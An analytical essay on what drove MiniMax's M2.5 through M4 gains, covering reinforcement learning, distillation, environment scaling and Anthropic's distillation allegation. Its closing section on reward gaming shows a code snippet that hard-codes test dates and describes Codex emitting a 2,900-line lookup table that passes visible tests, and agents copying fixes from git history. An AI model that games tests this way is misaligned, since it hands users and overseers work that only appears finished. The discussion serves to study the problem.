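| Wide Search (web search) | 62.3 | 70.3 | 75.2 | +8.0 | +4.9 |
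| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.0 | 85.2 | 89.8 | +7.2 | +4.6 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 61.0 | 65.0 | 72.0 | +4.0 | +7.0 |

MiniMax leaves M2.1 out of this comparison, so the table can't show how much of the gain to M2.5 was already present in M2.1. M2.5 didn't improve on M2.1 on every benchmark. In MiniMax's own results, it matched M2.1 on IFBench and scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam.

MiniMax observes that performance improved fastest where it had added new kinds of tasks: deep search, tool use and machine-learning engineering. Software repair, where M2 was already strong, improved more slowly. From M2.5 to M2.7, scores rose by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 1.4 points on Multi-SWE-bench.

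The largest gain in the table, 33.8 points on BrowseComp, is probably inflated. MiniMax says all three models ran in its own harness, but adds in a note that M2's BrowseComp score is the official one from Hugging Face. M2.5 and M2.7 ran with the rule that clears the history, so they had several fresh starts at a question. If M2 ran without that rule, part of the 33.8 points comes from the harness. The gain on Wide Search, for which MiniMax notes no such exception, is 12.9 points. M2's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware could settle the question by running M2 on BrowseComp with the rule.

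The office scores are the most surprising. MiniMax announced significant improvements in office work with M2.5, but M2.5 scored only one point more than M2 on GDPval-AA. If each point corresponds to 20 Elo points, as the published ratings suggest, M2.5 would beat M2 in about 53% of comparisons, and M2.7 would beat M2.5 in about 85%. By this measure, most of the series' improvement in producing documents came after M2.5.

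### Why the gains can't be divided between data and reinforcement learning

Suppose MiniMax adds 10,000 search questions to its training. It uses them both for supervised fine-tuning on good answers and for reinforcement learning, where the model attempts the questions and is rewarded for each correct answer. If the search score then rises by 20 points, we can't tell from the score whether fine-tuning added 18 of those points and reinforcement learning 2, or the reverse.

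The pattern MiniMax points out, that gains follow new task families, reflects the combined effect of all the changes between models. It does count against the simple reading that scaling up reinforcement learning improves all of a model's skills together, because GDPval-AA should then have risen between M2 and M2.5, when BrowseComp and Toolathlon rose so much. The table fits the narrower reading well, that a model improves at the kinds of work it trains on, but it would fit equally well if most of the learning happened by imitation.

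MiniMax could separate the two by publishing M2.5's scores after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. The closest evidence in the technical report comes from an experiment MiniMax ran while designing M2, to find out whether it could save computation by letting some layers look only at nearby text. It built models at M2's scale with and without this change, gave both supervised fine-tuning, and tested them. The unmodified model therefore resembles M2 before reinforcement learning, and its scores can be compared with those MiniMax published for M2.

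| Benchmark | Experimental model after fine-tuning | M2 as released | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 53.4 | 75.7 | +22.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.7 | 69.4 | +14.7 |
| xBench (web search) | 58.0 | 72.0 | +14.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.3 | 78.0 | +2.7 |

The released model is far better at tasks that require tools but only slightly better at science questions, as expected if reinforcement learning mainly taught M2 to act as an agent.

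I wouldn't rely too heavily on these differences. The experimental model may have had less pre-training or worse examples, and the harnesses and the selection of questions may have differed. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, are also a clear sign that the two aren't simply an earlier and a later stage of one model. The experimental model scored 86.7, while M2 scored at most 84, because M2.7 gained 16 points over M2 and the maximum is 100. Either the tests differed or M2's later training made it slightly worse at mathematics. Still, a gap of at least 14 points on three agent benchmarks suggests that supervised fine-tuning alone didn't produce M2's skill. This comparison concerns M2, though, and M2.5 may have had much better examples to imitate.

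### Teacher models

The main alternative to MiniMax's explanation is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate teacher models. The technical report describes using it for search, office documents, finance and slides. The teachers work in varied harnesses so that the student doesn't get used to a single layout of tools. For slides, MiniMax prefers teachers whose work has the visual quality it wants the student to learn.

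This explanation fits the scores well. Three of the five largest gains in the table are on BrowseComp, Wide Search and GDPval-AA, which test fields where MiniMax used teachers. A better teacher, or more of its attempts, could raise these scores even if Forge and the rewards did not improve.

A student can also outperform its teachers without reinforcement learning. If a teacher answers half of a set of search questions correctly and MiniMax keeps only the correct attempts, the student isn't trained on the teacher's failures. With several teachers, it can also learn different strengths from each. So M2.7's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp (77.8 to 74.7) and RISE (64.3 to 58.8) doesn't rule out distillation, even from a similar Claude model. MiniMax doesn't name the teachers in its report.

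The report contains no such statement about coding. The software repair tasks come with tests, so the model can learn from its own attempts. For building applications, MiniMax writes that "the model" produced the examples under instructions from the company's experts, which suggests that it was one of MiniMax's own models.

### Anthropic's allegation

Anthropic gives a different account of the coding data. In late February 2026, less than two weeks after M2.5's release, it accused MiniMax and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting Claude's capabilities to train their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic said that MiniMax's requests concentrated on agentic coding and on using and coordinating tools, and that it noticed the requests before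 MiniMax released the model it was training.

If the count of 13 million exchanges is right, they would provide plenty of data for supervised fine-tuning. If one exchange is a request with its reply, and an attempt at a coding task takes 80 exchanges, the total is about 160,000 attempts. Even if MiniMax rejected half, it would have about 80,000 full records of a stronger agent at work.

MiniMax also has an innocent reason to send Claude many requests, because it compares its models with Claude on dozens of benchmarks. But four runs of SWE-bench Verified at 80 requests per problem come to only 160,000 requests, so reaching 13 million would take about 80 evaluations of that size. A company running ordinary evaluations wouldn't need fraudulent accounts, unless it was trying to get around Anthropic's restrictions on access from China.

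Anthropic, however, competes with MiniMax and has a commercial interest in the accusation. It attributed the traffic to MiniMax using metadata and infrastructure evidence that outsiders can't inspect. Distillation is a normal technique and MiniMax discloses using it, so the dispute is over whose models it distilled and whether it had permission. Some of its teachers may have been open-weight models whose licences allow distillation. The technical report, published three months after the accusation, doesn't address it.

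The allegation, if true, would easily explain several of M2.5's traits. Claude's records could have taught the model to work well in Claude Code, request several tools at once and plan before coding. M2.5's gains over M2 also fit the allegation, with 19.5 points on Toolathlon and almost none on office work. But training in MiniMax's own coding environments would likely produce the same pattern, so the scores don't favour Anthropic's account over MiniMax's.

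The allegation also would not show that reinforcement learning contributed little. Training a model to imitate good examples first makes reinforcement learning more productive, because a model that never solves a task earns no reward to learn from. Both companies could therefore be right about what happened. But the allegation, if true, would weaken the claim that M2.5 learned its working habits from rewards in real-world environments, since it could have copied many of them from a model that already had them.

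### M2.7 and the harness it rewrote

MiniMax released M2.7 on 18 March 2026, five weeks after M2.5. The two are the best-matched pair in the series because MiniMax tested them together for the technical report. M2.7's gains over M2.5 varied widely, with 0.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, 14.1 on RISE and 23.2 on Finance Modeling Pro. An improvement to the learning rule or to Forge would probably have raised scores more evenly, so new data is the likelier cause of the large gains. MiniMax attributes the 13-point rise on NL2Repo to new data.

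M2.7 also took part in its own development. MiniMax had the model read logs from training runs, diagnose problems, fix code and adjust settings, while researchers decided on the major changes. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handled 30% to 50% of the team's daily work on these runs. M2.7 also spent 100 rounds improving an internal coding harness without human help. It analysed failed attempts, edited the harness and tested the result. Among other changes, it added a way to detect when an agent was stuck in a loop.

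MiniMax reports that improving the harness raised performance on its internal tests by 30%. This didn't require changing the model's weights, so harness improvements can raise the scores of each new release even if the model is no better, unless the company reruns the old model in the new harness.

M2.7's result on MLE Bench Lite reflects both the model and its harness. The model had 24 hours for each of 22 machine-learning competitions, and the harness made it write down what it had tried and criticize its own work before the next round. It won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions over three trials, and in its best trial it won nine gold, five silver and one bronze. M2.5 scored 51.5%, so if both models had the same harness, M2.7 made better use of it. MiniMax doesn't report a run without the notes and self-criticism, so how much they added is unknown.

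### M3 and what its chief executive said about it

The natural experiment does not extend to M3, which MiniMax released on 1 June 2026. M3 has a new architecture, accepts images and video, and has a context window of a million tokens. Its attention mechanism selects relevant blocks of earlier text and computes attention over only those, which at a million tokens cuts the computation per token to a twentieth of the previous generation's. When M3 outscores M2.7, the cause could therefore be the network, the pre-training or the post-training.

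MiniMax also changed the environments by building a simulated user that clarifies what it wants, objects to proposed solutions and changes the subject, as real users do. Most training tasks for coding agents consist of one request followed by a long attempt. The simulated user makes the environments more realistic in a way the M2.5 documents don't mention. MiniMax used it in both training and evaluation, so a model may do well on the evaluation because it practised with the same simulator.

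M3 scored 59.0% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 56.2% for M2.7. On NL2Repo, outside researchers list M3 at 42.1, which is 2.3 points above MiniMax's figure for M2.7, though the tests may have differed in their details. The previous step had brought a gain of 13 points in a network of the same size, which coincided with new data on whole repositories. M3 gained far less, even though its network is much larger and has a new architecture.

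The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) calls M3 a setback in its report on a MiniMax event on 6 December, *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026). The word is the reporter's, and the published scores show no decline with M3. "Setback" more plausibly describes M3's position among its competitors, since DeepSeek was soon offering a better-rated model at about a tenth of the cost per task.

Yan Junjie, MiniMax's chief executive, gave an organizational explanation at the event. While M3 was in development, only one department worked on language models, and the company was also pursuing video and other products. Over the following five months it put everyone on a single goal. Yan also said that MiniMax had rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure in the past year, including computing clusters, storage and the sandboxes in which agents run. He was presenting a successful new model, so he had reason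 to make the previous one look like a turning point. But if his account is even roughly right, good reinforcement learning methods weren't enough to keep MiniMax competitive, and the company has since replaced much of the infrastructure behind M2.5.

### M4 and Forge V2.0

M4 followed on 3 December, with about 12 times as many parameters as M2.5. It uses 66 billion of them for each token, nearly 7 times as many as M2.5. MiniMax used 20% as much computation for M4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, and plans to raise this to 50%. It never published the figure for M2.5, so readers cannot tell how much the share has grown.

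MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) reviews the system that trained M2.5. That first version established that end-to-end reinforcement learning could work with any agent, black-box or white-box, and included "an initial round of performance optimizations". This description is more modest than the one in February, when MiniMax said Forge had resolved the conflict between speed, stability and flexibility. The new version had to handle models of about three trillion parameters, contexts of a million tokens and clusters of 10,000 processors.

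At that size, failures become routine. If each of a million sandboxes had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given minute, one would fail every minute on average. Under the windowed FIFO rule, an attempt that crashed at the head of the queue could also hold up healthy attempts, because the window wouldn't move until something removed the crashed one. MiniMax says it added fault tolerance to the training and inference engines, the clusters and the sandboxes, so that a single failure no longer interrupts training. It also tuned the engines and the scheduling together.

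The larger change is in how MiniMax trained M4 across fields. It had mixed all fields in every stage for the M2 series, but for M4 it trained 28 specialist models, each in its own field, and merged them into one. 凤凰网 reports that the merging methods included multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempt, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. A common form of the objective is

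$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{k}(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the student's attempt, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_k$ is the specialist for that kind of task. The difference is large when the student writes something the specialist would hardly ever write, so training steers it away from such text. The student gets a signal for every token, instead of one reward at the end, and it learns to recover from its own mistakes because those are the situations it practises in.

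This method makes it hard to attribute a skill to reinforcement learning or distillation alone. A specialist may have learned to repair software from rewards, while M4 learned it from the specialist. The teachers are MiniMax's own models, so the word "distillation" in a technical description doesn't by itself imply copying from a competitor.

MiniMax now makes a stronger claim for reinforcement learning than it did in February. It então called reinforcement learning "one of the key drivers" of progress, but in the Forge V2.0 post it calls it "the core engine" behind M4's gains. M4 ties with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the highest-rated open model on Artificial Analysis' current index, and MiniMax's own table ranks it first among open-weight models on 27 of 30 benchmarks. Some of those comparisons are uneven. On one coding benchmark, an automatic grader scored M4 while human voters scored its rivals,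 and another MiniMax model graded two of the finance tests.

M4 differs from M2.7 in size, attention mechanism, pre-training, infrastructure and the way its skills were combined, so it is even harder to attribute differences in their scores to any one factor than it is within the M2 series.

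## Controlled experiments on the same methods

MiniMax has not published any experiment that varies one part of M2.5's reinforcement learning at a time. But it tested CISPO on another model, and outside researchers have since varied the learning rule, the environments and some of the rewards. Nearly all of these experiments used models far smaller than M2.5.

### CISPO on mathematics problems

*MiniMax-M1* compares CISPO with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which measures each attempt against the average of its group, and DAPO, which raises GRPO's upper clipping limit. Both keep PPO's clipping. MiniMax used each of the three rules to train Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, straight after pre-training, and tested the resulting models on the AIME 2024 competition. CISPO scored higher than both GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO in half the steps,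 which MiniMax reports as a "2x speedup".

A faster start doesn't show that a rule ends up better, since the slower one may catch up. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked at where each rule levels off. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and fitted a curve to each run:

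$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the success rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that $R_C$ approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

In experiments that changed one part of a basic recipe at a time, CISPO had a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers, the fix MiniMax had found for M1, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

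Both effects shrank in a second test. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe and then reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Switching from CISPO back to DAPO changed the ceiling by no more than the error margin of 0.02. CISPO was still more efficient, with a $B$ of 2.01 against 1.77. If the two curves had the same halfway point, DAPO would need about 16% more computation to reach 90% of its gain, far less than the twofold difference in MiniMax's test. Removing the 32-bit repair also made little difference to the small model, but keeping it helped Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

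CISPO's clearest advantage was that it needed little tuning. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same results, whereas the best performance DAPO could reach depended on its clipping limit. GSPO, which clips by the probability ratio of a whole sequence instead of each token, came close to CISPO on the small model. But some GSPO runs suddenly got worse partway through, and on Scout, restarting from an earlier copy of the weights didn't fix the problem.

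The Scout runs are the most relevant to M2.5, because Scout and M2.5 are both large mixture-of-experts models. The runs support MiniMax's choice of CISPO and of 32-bit numbers, but only for problems that the model answers in a single response, without tools. Khatri and colleagues leave agents to future work.

### CISPO on agent tasks

On agent tasks, *ARLArena* found that CISPO performed worse than the rule it was meant to improve on. It trained Qwen3-4B on a household text game (ALFWorld), a simulated shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and mathematics with a Python tool. The table gives success rates in percent. A mathematics problem counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

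| Task | GRPO | CISPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.4 | 54.4 | 78.6 |
| WebShop | 57.7 | 54.7 | 72.5 |
| Sokoban | 83.9 | 26.0 | 82.2 |
| AIME | 50.0 | 36.5 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.8 | 30.9 | 38.0 |

*ARLArena* also reports averages of 46.2 for GRPO, 34.0 for CISPO and 52.3 for GSPO. These averages mix percentages with game scores on other scales, and Sokoban alone accounts for more than half of the gap between CISPO and GRPO. CISPO was only slightly behind GRPO on WebShop and level with it on AIME 2025.

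On ALFWorld, CISPO learned faster than GRPO at first, then collapsed around step 130. Its updates became enormous, and the model stopped writing its actions in the required format. *ARLArena* analyzes SAPO, another rule with loose clipping, and traces such collapses to training that keeps pushing down the probability of failed attempts after they have already become much less likely. Leaving those attempts out of the update raised CISPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 54.4% to 78.9%, level with GSPO.

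The comparison may underrate MiniMax's own version of CISPO. *ARLArena*'s formula puts a lower limit on the importance weight, while MiniMax set this limit so low that it had no effect. Suppose a failed attempt contains a token whose probability has already fallen from 0.03 to 0.01. MiniMax's version gives it a weight of 0.33. A lower limit of 0.8 would raise the weight to 0.8, so training would push more than twice as hard against the kind of attempt to which *ARLArena* attributes the collapse.

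CISPO has also failed outside agent tasks. *VESPO* (2026) reports that training with CISPO collapsed near step 280 in one comparison, and collapsed early when Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained to write code. *VESPO* and *ARLArena* each propose a rule of their own and report that it performed best, as papers proposing a method usually do.

The other rules can also be unstable. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO with a raised upper limit collapsed at about step 160 on agentic reasoning and coding, and a different form of importance sampling prevented the collapse. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a model with 11 billion active parameters, reports that GSPO failed to converge consistently in a mixture-of-experts model. This result makes it doubtful that MiniMax would have done better with GSPO, even though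 it was the best of the three rules in the table.

*ARLArena* also tested training on attempts from an outdated version of the model, a problem that Forge faces too. Success on ALFWorld fell from 60.8% to 52.7% when the system collected more attempts at a time, so that later updates used older data. A little delay seems harmless, since Khatri and colleagues got equally good results on mathematics when they let training run up to four or eight steps ahead of generation. MiniMax hasn't said how old the attempts in Forge could become.

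M2.5 is evidence that CISPO can train a large agent without the training collapsing. But MiniMax also removed abnormal attempts, which may have had some of the same effect as *ARLArena*'s filter. The small experiments suggest that CISPO alone wouldn't have kept training stable without the rest of MiniMax's setup.

### More environments or more varied ones

When MiniMax released M2.5, it was unclear whether an agent keeps improving as its developers add environments. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the number of environments from zero to 1,978, each made of a database and tools for reading and changing it. Over that range, the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and the score rose more slowly after that.

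The environments probably account for only part of the rise. The score at zero environments matches that of the original Qwen3-8B, but the trained models had also imitated 40,000 trajectories from a stronger ByteDance model. Half of the rise comes from one test, web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns at a much smaller scale, with 50, 75 and 85 environments. But the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so the smaller second gain would be expected even if every environment were equally useful.

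The most careful answer comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters while varying the number of environments, tasks or attempts and holding the other two fixed. They measured loss as $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on held-out tasks, and fitted

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty,$$

where $D$ is the quantity that grows, $K$ is a constant and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ becomes. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means faster progress. The last column of the table follows from the exponents, because doubling $D$ multiplies the removable part of the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$.

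| What grows | Example | Exponent | Cut in removable loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | an unfamiliar code repository or app | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures | a different tool interface or test-output format | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | a new problem to solve | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts | another try at the same task | 0.11 | 7% |

So gains continue, but each one requires adding more worlds than the last. On such a curve, going from 100 to 200 worlds brings the same proportional cut as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

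What developers add also matters. When He and colleagues replaced 64 variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories, keeping the total at 64 software environments, success in unfamiliar repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments.

This makes MiniMax's total of 200,000 coding environments less impressive if it counts tasks, because many of those tasks would share a repository and so belong to one world. MiniMax's approach may still have been a good use of money. He and colleagues estimate that generating a task costs $0.18, compared with $4.10 for an environment. They also estimate that a new world is the best use of money only if it costs no more than about $40, and a repository with a working test setup could well cost more.

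Adding more environments can also hurt performance. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2026) trained agents that receive images on up to 200 kinds of environment, using a fixed amount of compute. Performance fluctuated and sometimes fell as the number of kinds grew. A subset of 30, chosen to cover many abilities without conflicting, did better than the full pool. The harm came largely from the images. Training one model on a mixture of environments, rather than a separate model for each, lowered scores by 10.7% with images but only 1.3% when the same environments were in text. M2.5 works with text, so it should be closer to the text result.

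The tasks don't have to be realistic either. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on synthetic exercises such as finding a function or tracing its dependencies. The agents gained 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, although the exercises didn't include repairing bugs. They gained 5.1 points on Commit-0 Lite, where agents rebuild libraries. MiniMax emphasizes that its environments are "real-world", but for short repairs, much of the benefit may come from learning to navigate a codebase.

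None of these experiments used close to 200,000 environments. He and colleagues varied each quantity over a 32-fold range, and they defend the order of the exponents but not their exact values. That order held in all 21 settings they tried, so M2.5 probably also gained more from new repositories than from extra tasks in old ones. How much it gained from its last 100,000 environments is unknown.

### Tasks whose tests are wrong

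An extra environment is useful only if its tests reward the right repairs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks built from GitHub pull requests, much as MiniMax builds its own. Two language models judged every condition in the fail-to-pass tests. Their objection to a condition counted only if the tests actually rejected a reasonable alternative repair. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had at least one test that rejected correct work.

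Zhang and colleagues then trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and another on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. Over three runs each, the copy trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The two sets shared 314 tasks, so the gains came from replacing the other 198.

Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, brought no such gain. Of the never-solved tasks in the original set, 74% had a test that rejects correct repairs, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. But a task on which every attempt fails hardly affects GRPO, because no attempt is better than the group's average. The harm comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, where the reward can depend on whether an attempt happens to guess a detail missing from the description.

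The opposite error was also common. At least 26% of the distinct repairs that passed the tests were wrong. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of these wrong repairs, but this didn't detectably change scores on new tasks. Catching more might still help.

MiniMax's pipeline includes a step meant to prevent the first error by having a model add missing requirements to the description. Such repairs can work very well, and one added sentence raised a task's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. But only 184 of the 588 repairs that Zhang and colleagues attempted passed their checks, so MiniMax's step probably leaves many faulty tasks in place unless it also discards many. MiniMax also moved towards harder tasks as training went on, and in SWE-Gym the hardest tasks were the most likely to be faulty. The size of the effect may differ for a model as large as M2.5, but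 the kinds of error should be the same because they come from the pull requests, not the model.

### Rewards for speed and for intermediate steps

M2.5's completion-time reward has much less experimental support than CISPO. Khatri and colleagues tested a simpler relative of it, a penalty on long answers:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{14{,}000-n}{2{,}000}-1,\; -1,\; 0\right),$$

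where $n$ is the answer's length in tokens. An answer of 12,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 13,000 loses 0.5 and one of 14,000 loses 1. Only correct answers received the penalty, so the model couldn't gain by failing quickly.

In their main recipe, Khatri and colleagues controlled length by interrupting the model after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens and telling it to answer. Replacing the interruptions with the length penalty brought no improvement, and any change in the performance ceiling was within the margin of error. The penalty didn't visibly harm accuracy compared with interruptions, but this experiment didn't compare it with having no length limit. The penalty also affected only very long answers, whereas a completion-time reward can favour the faster of two short attempts.

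In another of their experiments, increasing the maximum length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also slowed learning, moving the halfway point from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. A speed reward that discouraged long reasoning could therefore make training look more efficient for a long time while lowering the level the model eventually reaches.

Pressure towards brevity can also have opposite effects on different tasks. *ARLArena* changed how GRPO averages over tokens, in a way that favours shorter sequences. Success rose from 62.4% to 72.6% on ALFWorld, but fell from 83.9% to 68.7% on Sokoban and from 50.0% to 27.6% on AIME. The uneven weighting of tokens, rather than brevity itself, may have caused the drops. Still, a single speed reward across M2.5's mathematics, coding and search tasks could easily have helped in one field and hurt in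 another.

In experiments by He and colleagues, process rewards with at least three checkable signals during each attempt had the same effect as collecting 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. Attempts have the lowest exponent in their table, so this would cut the part of the loss that more attempts can remove by only about 4% to 8%. The process rewards didn't change the exponents for environments or tasks. MiniMax's process reward, which mostly penalizes mixed languages and badly formed tool requests, may give less information than those signals.

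Little of this applies to the completion-time reward. The length experiments involved no tools, so they can't show whether rewarding speed teaches a model to run independent tests at the same time.

### Training in several harnesses

MiniMax trained M2.5 in many harnesses so that it would work in unfamiliar ones. *DCAS* (2026) gives some evidence that narrow training causes models to do poorly in unfamiliar harnesses. Every base model's scores varied less across harnesses than those of any fine-tuned model. Part of this difference may only reflect the base models' low scores, because a model that solves few tasks in any harness has little room to vary.

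*DCAS* also suggests that a model doesn't need to train in hundreds of harnesses. Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories with explicit plans, all collected in a single harness, transferred to other versions of that harness and to harnesses the model had never trained in. If planning carries over in this way, M2.5 could have learned to work across harnesses by imitating well-planned attempts.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another coding model whose developers varied the harnesses during fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They added 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from outside harnesses, including OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and kept each harness's own way of starting sub-agents and shortening the context. They found in internal evaluations that this variety improved generalization. They then ran reinforcement learning in the harness they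 deploy.

The closest evidence for reinforcement learning itself comes from He and colleagues, who found an exponent of 0.28 for structures. These include the tools an agent can call and the format of their output. Training with more tool interfaces helped about as much as training on more tasks. But the study's software tests used unfamiliar repositories rather than unfamiliar harnesses.

These results make it plausible that training in varied harnesses helped M2.5. They don't show that it needed hundreds of harnesses, or that the variety had to come during reinforcement learning. M2.5's long tasks might benefit more than the short ones in these experiments, because harnesses differ most in how they handle a context that is nearly full.

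### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only improves reliability, the trained model should score higher at $k=1$, but the original model should catch up as $k$ grows.

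*What Broke & Why* (2026) firmly supports the reliability view: "RL sharpens. It does not expand." Its evidence is an experiment on Qwen3-14B that cost about three dollars. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The reliability view predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Solving 20 of 30 problems before training and 19 after would give those pass@64 scores, so the whole drop may come from one problem.

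The evidence for new abilities covers more models and tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested several models on multi-turn tasks with three learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. The trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew. This held for Qwen3 models, a Llama model that writes code and a model that plays a game from images. The paper also includes a test on Terminal-Bench.

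*KARL* (2026) reports using reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air, a mixture-of-experts model, to search for information. Of the questions the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least some of the time. It sometimes failed 6.4% of the questions the original had always solved, but there were none of these it always failed. The paper calls this direct evidence of expanded capabilities.

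But failing 16 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail 16 attempts in a row about 72% of the time. If training raises its chance to 10%, it will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. The question then moves from "unsolved" to "partly solved", even though the original model could already solve it occasionally. The questions also came from the training set, so the model had practised on them. The trained model's lead at every number of attempts is stronger evidence than the count of newly solved questions.

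Both sides may be right, because they mostly study different tasks. A mathematics problem takes one answer, while an agent's task can take dozens of steps that all have to go well. Suppose a task has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost never succeed in 64 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 98% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. Training can therefore make a practically impossible task feasible without teaching the agent any new kind of step.

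Entropy, which measures how varied a model's choices are, may show the same difference. Khatri and colleagues found that it fell throughout training on mathematics. Dong and colleagues found that it grew steadily in their tool-using agents, which suggests that those agents kept trying new approaches instead of settling on a few. Entropy is an unreliable guide to performance, though, since two of the mathematics runs had nearly the same entropy but one scored much higher.

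M2.5's tasks are long, so the agent experiments are the better guide to it. Based on them, M2.5 can probably complete some tasks that it couldn't have completed in any reasonable number of attempts before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check this directly because MiniMax hasn't released the weights from just before that stage.

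## Reward gaming and the model in use

Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever the reward measures. If a program gives full reward to work that doesn't do the task, training can teach the model to produce such work. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive. M2.5 was at risk of this because its coding reward came from a limited set of tests and its completion-time reward favoured the quickest way of passing them.

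### A repair that only satisfies the tests

Suppose an agent repairing the calendar library's add_months function finds out which dates the two new tests use. It puts these lines at the top of the function:

```python
if date == Date(2025, 1, 31) and months == 1:
    return Date(2025, 2, 28)
if date == Date(2024, 1, 31) and months == 1:
    return Date(2024, 2, 29)
```

Both new tests and the 60 old ones pass, so the attempt earns the full performance reward. But adding a month to 31 March still crashes the program, because there is no 31 April.

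The agent could learn the dates from an example in the bug report, from test files left in the container, or from the project's git history. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that agents attempting SWE-bench Verified found later versions of the code by searching the git history. An agent could also write a repair that handles only January by mistake, which would pass both tests and earn the same reward as a deliberate trick.

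The completion-time reward could make this problem worse. With the illustrative values used earlier, a proper repair that takes ten minutes earns 1.15 in total and a special case that takes four minutes earns 1.18, so the update would favour the special case. MiniMax doesn't say whether failed attempts can earn the completion-time reward, but restricting it to successes wouldn't help here, because the special case counts as a success.

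Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a more elaborate version in *SpecBench*. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, and hid other tests that combined the features. When asked for a C compiler, the coding agent Codex produced a 2,900-line table containing the expected output of each visible test program. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program around the agent dropped that compiler because the table scored higher. The experiment involved no training, but reinforcement learning also favors behavior that scores higher.

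Such blatant tricks were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. The study included M2.7 but gives no separate result for it.

Zhao and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In another experiment they cite, cheating in just 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples led to severe cheating during the reinforcement learning that followed. M2.5 went through both stages in that order, so MiniMax's filtering of the fine-tuning examples matters as well as its reward design.

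### MiniMax's guards

Pass-to-pass tests cover only what already worked. They would catch a version of add_months that returned 28 February for every date, but not a repair that is too narrow. Writing more tests helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests of combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler. Tests also can't show whether an agent wrote its fix or copied it from later git history, which MiniMax doesn't mention removing from its containers.

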